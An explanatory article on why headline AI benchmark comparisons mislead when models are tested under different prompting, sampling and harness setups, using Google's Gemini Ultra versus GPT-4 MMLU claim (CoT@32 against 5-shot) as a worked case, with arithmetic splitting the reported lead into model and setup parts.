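# Headline benchmark comparisons between AI models tested under different prompting and sampling setups

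## How a benchmark score is produced and what a launch comparison claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Testers run an AI model on the tasks, mark its answers, and report a score, usually the percentage it got right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, often alongside a rival's score. A headline comparison is a claim in this launch material that one model scores higher than another on a named benchmark. A well-known example is Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023, which compared Gemini's 90.0% on a benchmark called MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, although the two models were tested using different procedures.

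Launch posts have taken over much of the role of peer-reviewed papers in establishing which model is best at what. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 139 model releases from eleven developers in 2025 and counts 231 different benchmarks in the announcements. Only one developer used each of 63.2% of these benchmarks. A reader comparing two companies' models therefore often has just a few shared benchmark names to go on, and a name leaves out most of what happened in the test. The setup is everything apart from the model that affects its score, including the prompt, the number of attempts, the surrounding software and the computing power allowed. It can differ greatly between two scores reported under the same benchmark name.

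### The MMLU exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The exam covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. The 2020 paper reports 14,079 questions in the test set, but *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, lists 14,042 for the version in use.

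The 89.8% figure for human experts comes from the same paper. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated it, without testing any experts, from the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions (around 87% for medical licensing), and made an educated guess where they had no such score. The estimate describes someone who would be a top candidate in every subject at once, which is closer to a panel of specialists than to any one person. The people who did take the test were unspecialised workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they scored 34.5%. A model that scores 90.0% is therefore 0.2 points above an estimate with no stated margin of error.

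MMLU no longer separates the best models. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models on it are statistically indistinguishable. MMLU is a standard example, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes that leading models now routinely exceed 90% on it. At scores that high, the exam's flaws start to matter. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of the exam is faulty because of wrong answer keys, unclear wording, or options with no single right answer. In the virology section, the faulty share was 57%. When they dropped the faulty virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 went from 16th place to first. Some models have probably also seen MMLU questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than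 Humans?* (2026) found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, and that changing the surface form of questions cut accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models.

Developers have mostly moved on from MMLU. In the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, it ranked tenth in popularity overall but 35th among closed models. It is still a useful teaching example because researchers have documented its scoring better than almost any other benchmark's.

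### One question, from prompt to mark

One exam question asks how glucose enters a muscle cell. The correct answer is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. The wrong options involve insulin, an enzyme, and a different family of transporters.

In the original procedure, the tester sends the model a single block of text that opens with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the subject's name. Five solved questions from that subject follow, then the glucose question with its four options, then the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The tester compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. If that letter is A, the model earns the point.

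The tester makes several choices, including how many solved questions to put in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts with one solved example and few-shot prompts with several. MMLU is conventionally run with five examples, or 5-shot. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five examples and about 37.7% with none. That gap of roughly six points is a setup effect, which is the change in one model's score when only the setup changes.

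Reading off the answer involves a choice too, and it can matter more than the examples. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that all ran 5-shot MMLU, with prompts that differed by a few words. The original code compares the four letters, as above. The code from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, requires the correct letter to be the model's most probable next token out of its entire vocabulary, so a model that would rather have written some other word gets nothing. A third program, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and wording together. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% respectively. Its rival Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so LLaMA led by nearly eight points under the first program and trailed by about four under the third. (EleutherAI's program has since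 changed to match the original.)

The tester can also let the model reason before it answers. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, each example pairs a question with a bare answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the steps between them. If Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the example explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. A large model shown such examples writes out its own steps on the next question, called a chain of thought. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It made little difference or slightly lowered scores on one-step problems, and small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and became less accurate. To find the source of the gain, Wei and colleagues also tested having the model print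 a row of dots in place of the steps and putting the reasoning after the answer, but neither change helped.

When a model generates text, the tester sets a temperature that controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable one. Higher temperatures let less probable tokens through, so repeated runs produce different reasoning and sometimes different answers. Testers have no agreed value, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0 among four popular code libraries for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

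In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this randomness by sampling 40 chains of thought for each question and taking the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With the same model and prompt, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with a single chain at temperature 0 to 74.4%. The rule for choosing among the samples also mattered. When they chose the answer with the highest average probability (adjusted for length), the score was 22.1%.

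### Why voting changes a score

It may seem odd that asking the same model the same thing 40 times should add 18 points. The arithmetic is simple, though. Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, the samples are independent, and all wrong samples agree on the same wrong option. A majority of five is right when three, four or five samples are right, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

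This comes to 0.68 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.32 at *p* = 0.4. With 33 samples the figures are about 0.88 and 0.12, so voting raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

The effect of voting on a whole exam score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on four questions in five and a 0.4 chance on the rest. Its expected score is 56% with one sample per question, but the same model's expected score is 61% with a vote of five samples and about 73% with a vote of 33. If the proportions are reversed, its expected score falls from 44% with one sample to 39% with five and about 27% with 33.

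Wrong answers are often spread across several options, which helps the right answer win a vote. If the right option has probability 0.4 and the three wrong ones 0.2 each, the right one tends to win a large vote even though most samples are wrong. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) call a question hard for voting when a single wrong answer is more likely than the right one. They ran GPT-3.5 on MMLU's high-school physics questions and found that accuracy rose with the first extra samples and then declined. By their account, this can happen because a few votes are enough to get the right answer on questions where the model strongly favors it, while further votes keep lowering accuracy on questions where the model slightly favors a wrong answer. The effect of voting therefore varies, and a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points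 from a published score.

A tester who has drawn several samples can also score them without any vote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all of them do. The same five independent samples on one question then give very different numbers:

| Scoring rule for five samples | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.4 |
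|---|---|---|
| Average over the samples | 60% | 40% |
| Majority vote (wrong samples agree) | 68% | 32% |
| At least one right (pass@5) | 99% | 92% |
| All five right (pass^5) | 8% | 1% |

Pass@k requires a person or program that can recognise a correct answer among the attempts. That is reasonable for code with good automatic checks, but much less so for an exam question whose answer the user doesn't know. Current reports still use both pass@k and average accuracy. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90% by pass@4 on every corrected benchmark in its audit. The model's average over four attempts is close to 90% on all but one of them, and the paper treats this average as the better guide to reliability on a single try.

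### Harness and reasoning effort

The harness is the software that presents the tasks, manages the model's memory and tools, and collects the answers. For a multiple-choice exam it can be a short script, but for agent benchmarks, where the model works through many steps with tools, it is a large program. Anthropic says that a test of an agent tests the harness and model together. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source Python projects, switching the harness alone changes the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

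Many recent models reason at length before answering, without any worked examples in the prompt, and their developers offer a "reasoning effort" setting that controls how much. This has made the wording of the prompt less important on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high effort, average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions. Evaluators also need to check that the effort setting reaches the model. In one of Epoch AI's runs, the setting was lost when requests went through a routing service to Amazon's servers, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels, and a score labeled "high effort" would have been mislabeled.

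### From two numbers to "A is better than B"

A headline comparison gives two models' scores under one benchmark name, which suggests that model A is better than model B at X, an ability such as knowledge, coding or reasoning. That conclusion depends partly on whether the benchmark measures X, and companies don't agree on what their benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the launch announcements featuring it presented it as a coding test.

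Chance is easier to rule out than differences in setup, at least on a large exam. For a model scoring near 90% on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is about half a point either way. For a model near 80% on GPQA Diamond, it is five or six points. A lead of three or four points on MMLU is therefore very unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it could easily come from the setup.

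Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models on MMLU with one simple prompt format and the same five examples per subject. Most results were close to the developers' published scores, but some differed by as much as 5.0 points, enough to change how two models ranked against each other. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was slightly ahead of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B in the published scores (78.5% to 77.6%) but behind it in the rerun (73.5% to 77.8%). The rerun was still not a perfectly equal test, because Anthropic's interface required Mai and Liang to reformat the prompt for Claude 2.1, which may account for some of its drop.

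The same change of setup can raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) compared two common ways of posing the science questions in the ARC Challenge benchmark. One scores each answer separately as a continuation of the question, and the other lists the options with letters, as MMLU does. Switching from the first to the second raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. Developers normally choose the setup for their own launches, and Biderman and colleagues, who maintain EleutherAI's evaluation harness, point out that evaluations also serve as advertisements.

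Gu and colleagues conclude that a bare statement like "model X scores Y" is generally uninterpretable. Comparing two such statements requires knowing the setup behind each score and having some idea of how much that setup affected that model's result. It also requires deciding whether "better" refers to scores under one fixed setup, to what users typically get, or to the most that anyone can get out of each model.

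## Recovering the setup behind each number: the Gemini Ultra launch

Google announced Gemini on December 6, 2023, in three sizes, with Ultra the largest. Readers could look in three places to find out how Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU: the launch post and web page, a results table in the technical report published the same day, and an appendix on page 44 of that report. Each source gives more detail than the one before, and the comparison with GPT-4 looks different in each.

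### The launch post, the press conference and the web page

In the launch post, *Introducing Gemini*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2023) gave Ultra's MMLU score as 90.0% and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the exam. They credited a "new benchmark approach to MMLU" that let Gemini reason before answering difficult questions, which worked much better than relying on its "first impression". An alert reader could infer that Google had not run the exam in the usual way, but the main text doesn't mention sampling or voting. According to a chart caption, Google calculated GPT-4's scores itself where published ones were missing.

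Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* quotes an even shorter version of the claim from the press conference, where Eli Collins, a vice president of product at Google DeepMind, said that Gemini had beaten human experts with a score of "over 90%". The unrounded score was 90.04%, which on an exam of 14,042 questions is about six correct answers more than 90% and about 34 more than the 89.8% estimate for experts.

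Google's launch web page showed scores of 90.0% for Ultra, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4 in one graphic. GPT-4's score was labeled "5-shot* (reported)", and the asterisk led to a small note that read "evaluations of previous SOTA [state-of-the-art] models use different prompting techniques". Google therefore disclosed the mismatch on the page, but didn't say how much it affected the scores or which model it favored.

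Sources that repeated the claim tended to omit even that much. The paragraph on Gemini's quality in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* attributes the 90.0% score and the human-expert claim to Google but doesn't give the setup. A later product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra*, repeats the human-expert claim without a score or a setup.

### Two setups, four scores

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, lists two MMLU scores each for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in its table of text benchmarks. With five worked examples in the prompt, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. With the procedure that Google labels CoT@32, Ultra scored 90.04% and GPT-4 scored 87.29%. The headline comparison used Ultra's CoT@32 score and GPT-4's five-example score.

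The table also marks where GPT-4's scores came from. Google copied the 86.4% from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and marked it "reported". It obtained the 87.29% itself in November 2023 by sending the exam to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets outside programs use the model. The two 5-shot scores therefore used the same number of worked examples but came from different testers, each with its own code and prompt wording, which can shift an MMLU score by several points. Google produced both CoT@32 scores with the same procedure, so that pair is better matched.

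The launch post calculated scores only where published ones were missing, so it used GPT-4's published MMLU score of 86.4%. But Google already had the 87.29% score for GPT-4, and could have printed it next to Ultra's 90.0% and still shown Ultra in the lead.

### How CoT@32 works

Google's full name for the procedure is uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each exam question, it goes as follows:

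1. The model writes 32 separate chains of thought.
2. The tester takes the final letter from each chain and counts the votes.
3. If the leading letter's share of the votes is above a threshold, that letter is the model's answer.
4. If it isn't, the tester ignores all 32 chains and uses the model's greedy answer, which is the option with the highest probability when the model answers directly, without reasoning.

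Google ran the procedure on MMLU's validation split, a separate set of fewer than 2,000 questions, picked the threshold that worked best, and applied it to the test questions. It did this separately for each model, so Ultra and GPT-4 may have had different thresholds.

Take the question about how glucose enters a muscle cell, where the right answer is A. Suppose 20 of the 32 chains end in A, nine in D and three in B. A has 62.5% of the votes. With a threshold of 60%, the answer is A. With a threshold of 70%, the agreement is too low, and the model gets the point only if its direct answer is also A. (These thresholds are invented, because Google didn't publish its own.)

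More generally, if *m* is the leading letter, *s* its share of the votes, *g* the direct answer and *t* the threshold, the procedure returns *m* when *s* > *t* and *g* otherwise. With four options, the leading letter always has at least a quarter of the votes, provided every chain ends in a valid letter. A threshold below 25% therefore turns the procedure into a plain majority vote, and a threshold of 100% turns it into direct answering. Since the tester can choose either extreme, the tuned procedure can't do worse than either method on the validation questions. It could do slightly worse on the test questions, but the difference should be small because the tester tunes only one setting, on a thousand or more questions.

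The appendix has scores for the separate ingredients, which the main table lacks:

| MMLU setup | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, main table | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Greedy answer, appendix | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority vote over 32 chains, appendix | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| CoT@32 (vote with fallback), appendix | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Reasoning and voting alone, the technique readers in 2023 would have recognised, raised Ultra's greedy score by one point. Ultra exceeds the human-expert estimate only in the bottom row.

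In the Ultra column, CoT@32 scores six points above the greedy answer. The two are identical on low-agreement questions, so the whole gain must come from questions where the chains agreed. CoT@32 also scores five points, or about 700 questions, above the plain vote. Those two methods differ only where the chains disagreed and CoT@32 fell back on the greedy answer, so on those questions Ultra's greedy answers must have been right about 700 more times than the vote. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a gain of about three points on the high-agreement questions and nothing on the rest.

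That is a strange result for Ultra. Google's stated intuition was that chains of thought can do harm when a model is plainly inconsistent, but this describes the pattern without explaining why GPT-4 didn't share it. Perhaps Ultra could recall many answers directly but reached wrong ones when it reasoned, and it may have seen some of the exam questions in its training data. The appendix has no breakdown by subject or question that would help test this.

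### What the procedure costs and what Google left out

The 5-shot exam requires one letter per question, while CoT@32 requires 32 written chains per question, or about 449,000 chains for one model on the full test. If a chain averages 200 tokens, which is a guess, the model writes 90 million tokens. Counting the votes, producing the direct answer, and applying the threshold take almost no compute. Choosing the threshold, however, requires another 32 chains for every validation question, plus the answer key for those questions.

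That last requirement makes the 90.0% setup hard to use at home, since a person with one question about a lease has no validation split of similar lease questions. The vote also relies on comparing 32 answers, which is easy with single letters but not with paragraphs of advice. In the week of the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, wondered when companies would build the method into their products so that a paying user could switch it on.

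Someone with full access to both models couldn't have repeated Google's run exactly. Neither the notes under the table nor the appendix includes the thresholds, the temperature, the prompt for the chains, the number of worked examples in that prompt, or the rule for a chain that ended without a clear letter. The Gemini Team said in a footnote that it planned to add more details before Ultra's general release. A later version of *Gemini* has the same MMLU scores and the same appendix explanation, still without the thresholds.

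Google also didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it had tested. OpenAI had released several by November 2023, and their scores could differ widely. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a Chinese family of models, lists scores for both the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023. Turbo scores lower on MMLU (84.7% against 86.4%) but much higher on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems (64.3% against 52.9%), and on HumanEval, a test of Python coding (83.7% against 67.0%).

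The evidence about which version of GPT-4 Google tested is mixed. Google's greedy MMLU score for GPT-4, 84.2%, is 2.2 points below OpenAI's published figure and close to Turbo's. But its MATH score for GPT-4, 52.9%, is far from Turbo's. *ChatGLM* lists exactly the same scores for the original GPT-4 on MATH and one other benchmark, so it probably copied them from Google and doesn't independently confirm them. Google seems more likely to have tested the older version, in which case a difference in prompts may explain the low MMLU score. If so, Google compared its unreleased model with a GPT-4 that OpenAI had already improved on.

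The "Gemini Ultra" column in the launch-day table also seems to cover at least two models. Google marked Ultra's coding and translation scores as coming from an instruction-tuned model, meaning one trained further to follow requests. The MMLU scores have no such mark, so they presumably come from the model before that training.

### The other rows of the table

MMLU was one of nine text benchmarks in the table. As with MMLU, the other eight comparisons are easier to judge when the reader knows how Google tested Ultra, how GPT-4 was tested, and who produced the GPT-4 score.

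| Benchmark | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Source of GPT-4 score | Setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.4%, majority of 32 chains | 92.0%, 5-shot chain of thought, extra training | OpenAI | Unmatched |
| DROP (reading) | 82.4, variable shots | 80.9, 3-shot | OpenAI | Unmatched |
| HumanEval (coding) | 74.4%, 0-shot, instruction-tuned | 67.0%, 0-shot | OpenAI | Same shots, different testers |
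| HellaSwag (common sense) | 87.8%, 10-shot | 95.3%, 10-shot | OpenAI | Same shots, different testers |
| MATH (competition maths) | 53.2%, 4-shot | 52.9%, 4-shot | Google, via API | Matched |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 83.6%, 3-shot | 83.1%, 3-shot | Google, via API | Matched |
| Natural2Code (coding) | 74.9%, 0-shot | 73.9%, 0-shot | Google, via API | Matched |
| WMT23 (translation) | 74.4, 1-shot, instruction-tuned | 73.8, 1-shot | Google, via API | Matched |

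Ultra leads in all four rows where Google tested both models itself, but never by more than a point. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, its lead is about 15 problems. Google could have shown a larger lead on MATH by using the GPT-4 score of 50.3% that other researchers had published, but it used its own higher measurement on the launch page. Ultra's only larger lead in the table from Google's own tests of both models is on MMLU with CoT@32.

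GSM8K is the clearest mismatch after MMLU. *Gemini* compares Ultra's 94.4% with a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique", but its table shows that Ultra used a vote over 32 chains of thought, while GPT-4 used a 5-shot chain of thought with no vote. Voting can raise scores a lot on this benchmark, as it did for PaLM. GPT-4 had a different advantage, which Google labels "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, or further training on solved examples. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* instead says that OpenAI mixed part of GSM8K's training set into GPT-4's original training data. The difference in voting probably favors Ultra and the difference in training probably favors GPT-4, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

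On DROP, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer, Google gave Ultra a "variable" number of examples and didn't explain how it varied. PaLM 2, the model that Gemini replaced, also got a variable number and scored 82.0, only 0.4 below Ultra and above GPT-4's 80.9 with three examples. Either PaLM 2 was already better than GPT-4 at this task, or the variable examples raised its score by a point or more.

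Ultra's largest lead, 7.4 points, is on HumanEval, where the two models' setup labels nearly match and neither prompt included examples. But the benchmark has only 164 problems, so the lead is about 12 problems, and each score has a margin of error of around seven points. OpenAI also ran the GPT-4 test. Still, some people who disliked the MMLU comparison found this one convincing, including a commenter quoted by thezvi who thought the coding scores looked like a real improvement.

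HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, is the only benchmark in the table on which Ultra scores below GPT-4, by 7.5 points. Google attributed the gap to training data. After the Gemini Team trained Ultra for a hundred more steps on web extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set, its score rose to 96.0% with one example in the prompt, against 92.3% for GPT-4 in Google's own one-example test. This shows how little extra training it takes to raise a HellaSwag score. It doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on such material, though Mowshowitz read it as a strong hint. Either way, the problem comes from the models' training, so matching the prompts wouldn't remove it.

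For the image benchmark MMMU, the comparison on the launch page was more careful than the one in the technical report, the reverse of what happened with MMLU. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams, Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt and 62.4% with a majority vote over 32. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% with one attempt. Google compared the two single-attempt scores on the launch page. The Gemini Team used the 62.4% in the introduction to the technical report and announced a lead of more than five points.

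The Gemini Team did flag a mismatch that worked against Gemini. Under its table of image results, it noted that many rival systems had been trained on the specific task while Gemini had not, which made the comparison "not apples-to-apples".

### The reaction in December 2023

Critics found the two MMLU pairs almost immediately. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the more complex of the two prompting methods, and that Google had kept these numbers off "the big stage". On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, patrickvonplaten, in *Gemini vs. GPT4*, listed the rows he considered comparable and concluded that Ultra was "not really" better. His list had 5-shot MMLU and HellaSwag, where GPT-4 leads clearly, and MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, where Ultra leads slightly. But it omitted the CoT@32 pair, which is a closer match than the 5-shot pair he included. That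 omission makes his list too unfavorable to Ultra, just as the launch page was too favorable.

Several critics also misread the label CoT@32. The 32 is the number of attempts at each question, but they took it for the number of worked examples in the prompt. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the result misleading and described CoT@32 as prompting "with 32 examples". The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, wrote of "32-shot learning", and a commenter in the Hugging Face thread asked what was inside the "32shots". Even people who write about AI for a living misread the label, so it is a poor substitute for a sentence of explanation.

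Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded by pointing to the technical report, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?*. He was right that the report has a like-for-like comparison, which shows Ultra ahead when both models use CoT@32. Google doesn't seem to have been trying to hide Ultra's weak spots. It ran GPT-4 through the same compute-heavy procedure, tuned a threshold for it, and published the resulting score, which narrowed Ultra's lead. It also published the 5-shot result, in which Ultra lost, and left the HellaSwag loss on the launch page.

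None of this justifies the graphic, which most people saw without opening the report. The defence is also limited because Google designed the procedure that produced Ultra's win. Mowshowitz was sarcastic about Ultra's score of 90.04%, which was just above the human estimate of 89.8%. The closeness proves nothing by itself, but a team that can invent a new way of answering has an obvious reason to keep trying procedures until the score passes a well-known threshold. The appendix doesn't include the number of other procedures the team tried.

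Lambert thought the mismatch in prompts mattered less than the lack of access. Google could test GPT-4, but almost nobody outside Google could test Ultra. At launch, Pichai and Hassabis offered it only to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts, with a wider release due in early 2024, and Google was still refining it through further training. The Ultra that people eventually used could therefore differ from the version Google had tested. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's partner Microsoft replied the following week with a GPT-4 score slightly above Ultra's, obtained with a more elaborate setup. Microsoft had no way to try the same setup on Ultra.

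Outsiders could test the middle-sized model, Gemini Pro, and they got lower scores than Google had. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT says study* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured 64.1% on MMLU in a setup that both they and Google called 5-shot, 7.7 points below Google's 71.8%. With chain of thought, they measured 60.6%, compared with Google's 79.13%. This second gap is hard to interpret because Google's score came from eight chains with the same kind of fallback that Ultra had. Google's safety filters may also explain some of the shortfall, since they blocked answers to certain questions and the researchers marked those as wrong.

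## Splitting a reported lead into a model part and a setup part

Google published enough MMLU scores to split Ultra's 3.64-point lead over GPT-4 into a model part and a setup part. The split can be calculated by subtraction in two valid ways, which give opposite results for which model is better.

### Two ways to split the lead

Write *S*(*m*, *e*) for the score of model *m* under setup *e*. When a company tests model A under setup *e*₁ and prints the result beside model B's score under setup *e*₂, the reported lead is *S*(A, *e*₁) − *S*(B, *e*₂). To split it, add and subtract a score that the headline leaves out. With B's score under *e*₁, this gives

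*S*(A, *e*₁) − *S*(B, *e*₂) = [*S*(A, *e*₁) − *S*(B, *e*₁)] + [*S*(B, *e*₁) − *S*(B, *e*₂)].

The first bracket compares the two models under the same setup, so it is the model part of the lead. The second is the setup effect on B. With A's score under *e*₂ instead, the lead becomes

*S*(A, *e*₁) − *S*(B, *e*₂) = [*S*(A, *e*₂) − *S*(B, *e*₂)] + [*S*(A, *e*₁) − *S*(A, *e*₂)].

Here the models meet under *e*₂, and the setup effect is A's.

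In the MMLU case, A is Ultra, B is GPT-4, *e*₁ is CoT@32 (a vote over 32 chains of thought, with a fallback to a direct answer), and *e*₂ is the 5-shot prompt. The main results table in *Gemini* has all four scores.

| Models compared under | Model part | Setup part | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT@32 | 90.04 − 87.29 = +2.75 | GPT-4's gain: 87.29 − 86.40 = +0.89 | 3.64 |
| 5-shot | 83.70 − 86.40 = −2.70 | Ultra's gain: 90.04 − 83.70 = +6.34 | 3.64 |

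When both models use CoT@32, Ultra scores higher, and the difference between the models accounts for three quarters of the reported lead. When both use the 5-shot prompt, Ultra scores 2.70 points lower, so the setup accounts for the whole lead plus those 2.70 points. Both calculations are correct, so someone defending Google's launch graphic could quote the top row and a critic could quote the bottom one.

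### Why the two splits disagree

The splits differ because CoT@32 raised Ultra's score by 6.34 points and GPT-4's by only 0.89. Statisticians call the 5.45-point difference an interaction, meaning that the size of the setup effect depends on the model. It comes from pairing Ultra with CoT@32, not from either one alone. The table includes it in the model part in the top row and in the setup part in the bottom row.

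Social scientists had to split gaps between groups long before anyone tested language models. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to a 1955 paper by the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. She split the gap between two populations' death rates into a part due to their different mixes of age, sex and race and a part due to different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race. Economists do the same with wage gaps. They usually pick one of the two groups as the reference, and the split can change depending on which one they pick. Kitagawa solved this by averaging the two groups. She also had a version that reports the interaction as a third component.

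Averaging the two MMLU splits gives a model part of 0.025 points and a setup part of 3.615. The 0.025 is the average of a 2.75-point win and a 2.70-point loss and matches no test that anyone ran, so it doesn't clearly show that the setup produced nearly all of the lead. The three-part version is more informative. Starting from the 5-shot scores, the model contributes −2.70 points, the setup's effect on GPT-4 contributes +0.89, and the interaction contributes +5.45. The lead therefore depends on CoT@32 raising Ultra's score more than GPT-4's.

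The ranking also reverses between the rows, which is a more serious problem than uncertainty about how to split the lead. GPT-4 leads with the 5-shot prompt and Ultra leads with CoT@32, so "Ultra is better than GPT-4 at MMLU" is neither true nor false unless the setup is specified.

A different scale can't remove this disagreement, because Ultra's and GPT-4's lines cross when their scores are graphed by setup. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, gives the general rule from measurement theory: some order-preserving rescaling can remove an interaction when the lines on a graph don't cross, but none can when they do. For example, suppose a setup halves every model's errors, moving one model from 80% to 90% and another from 90% to 95%. The second model stays ahead, and the gains are unequal in percentage points but equal as proportions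 of the errors, so the interaction disappears with the change of scale.

The ranking also reverses within Google's own tests, where the only change is the rule for turning the samples into an answer. GPT-4 led by 87.3% to 85.0% with a plain vote over 32 chains, but Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the fallback added. The 5-shot reversal is open to doubt because its two scores came from different testers. When Google ran both models with greedy answers, they practically tied, with Ultra at 84.0% and GPT-4 at 84.2%.

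Model rankings also reverse in recent tests of agents, where the harness is the main part of the setup. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding a single search assistant to otherwise identical software swapped the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse rankings within a benchmark. It warns that pooling results across benchmarks can cancel out a harness's effects on a model. For example, the model Kimi did worse than expected with the Codex harness on one benchmark and better than expected on another.

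### What Ultra's 90.0% implies about its answers

Most of Ultra's 6.34-point setup effect comes from the fallback, which raised the plain vote's score by five points, a gain large enough to imply something unusual about Ultra.

CoT@32 always returns either the vote's letter or the greedy letter, so it can be right only where at least one of them is right. Write *V*, *G* and *R* for the scores of the vote, the greedy answer and CoT@32. Then

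share of questions where only the greedy answer is right ≥ *R* − *V* = 90.0 − 85.0 = 5.0%,

share of questions where only the vote is right ≥ *R* − *G* = 90.0 − 84.0 = 6.0%.

So Ultra's two ways of answering must produce one right and one wrong answer on at least 11% of the exam, or roughly 1,500 questions. The corresponding bounds for GPT-4 are 0% and 3.1%, as expected from a vote that helps a little.

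Even 11% is enough only if the threshold picked the right method every time. Suppose it picked correctly on three of every four questions where only one method was right. To reach 90.0%, questions that only the vote got right would then have to make up 11.5% of the exam, and questions that only the greedy answer got right another 10.5%, for a total of 22%. If the two methods' mistakes were independent, the total would be about 26%. A total as close to that as 22% would be strange for one model answering the same questions twice, since a question that is hard to answer directly is usually hard to reason through as well.

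So either the agreement among Ultra's chains was a very good signal of when to trust them, or Ultra's direct and reasoned answers were wrong on surprisingly different questions (or some of both). Memorised exam questions could produce the second pattern. The 90.0% is still possible, but it would be unwise to assume that another model, or even Ultra on another exam, would gain as much from the same procedure.

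### A separate threshold for each model

The 2.75-point difference under CoT@32 comes from the best-matched comparison in Google's table, but Google didn't test the two models in exactly the same way. CoT@32 is a family of setups, one for each threshold *t*, and Google chose the threshold separately for each model. The difference is therefore *S*(Ultra, *e* with Ultra's threshold) − *S*(GPT-4, *e* with GPT-4's threshold).

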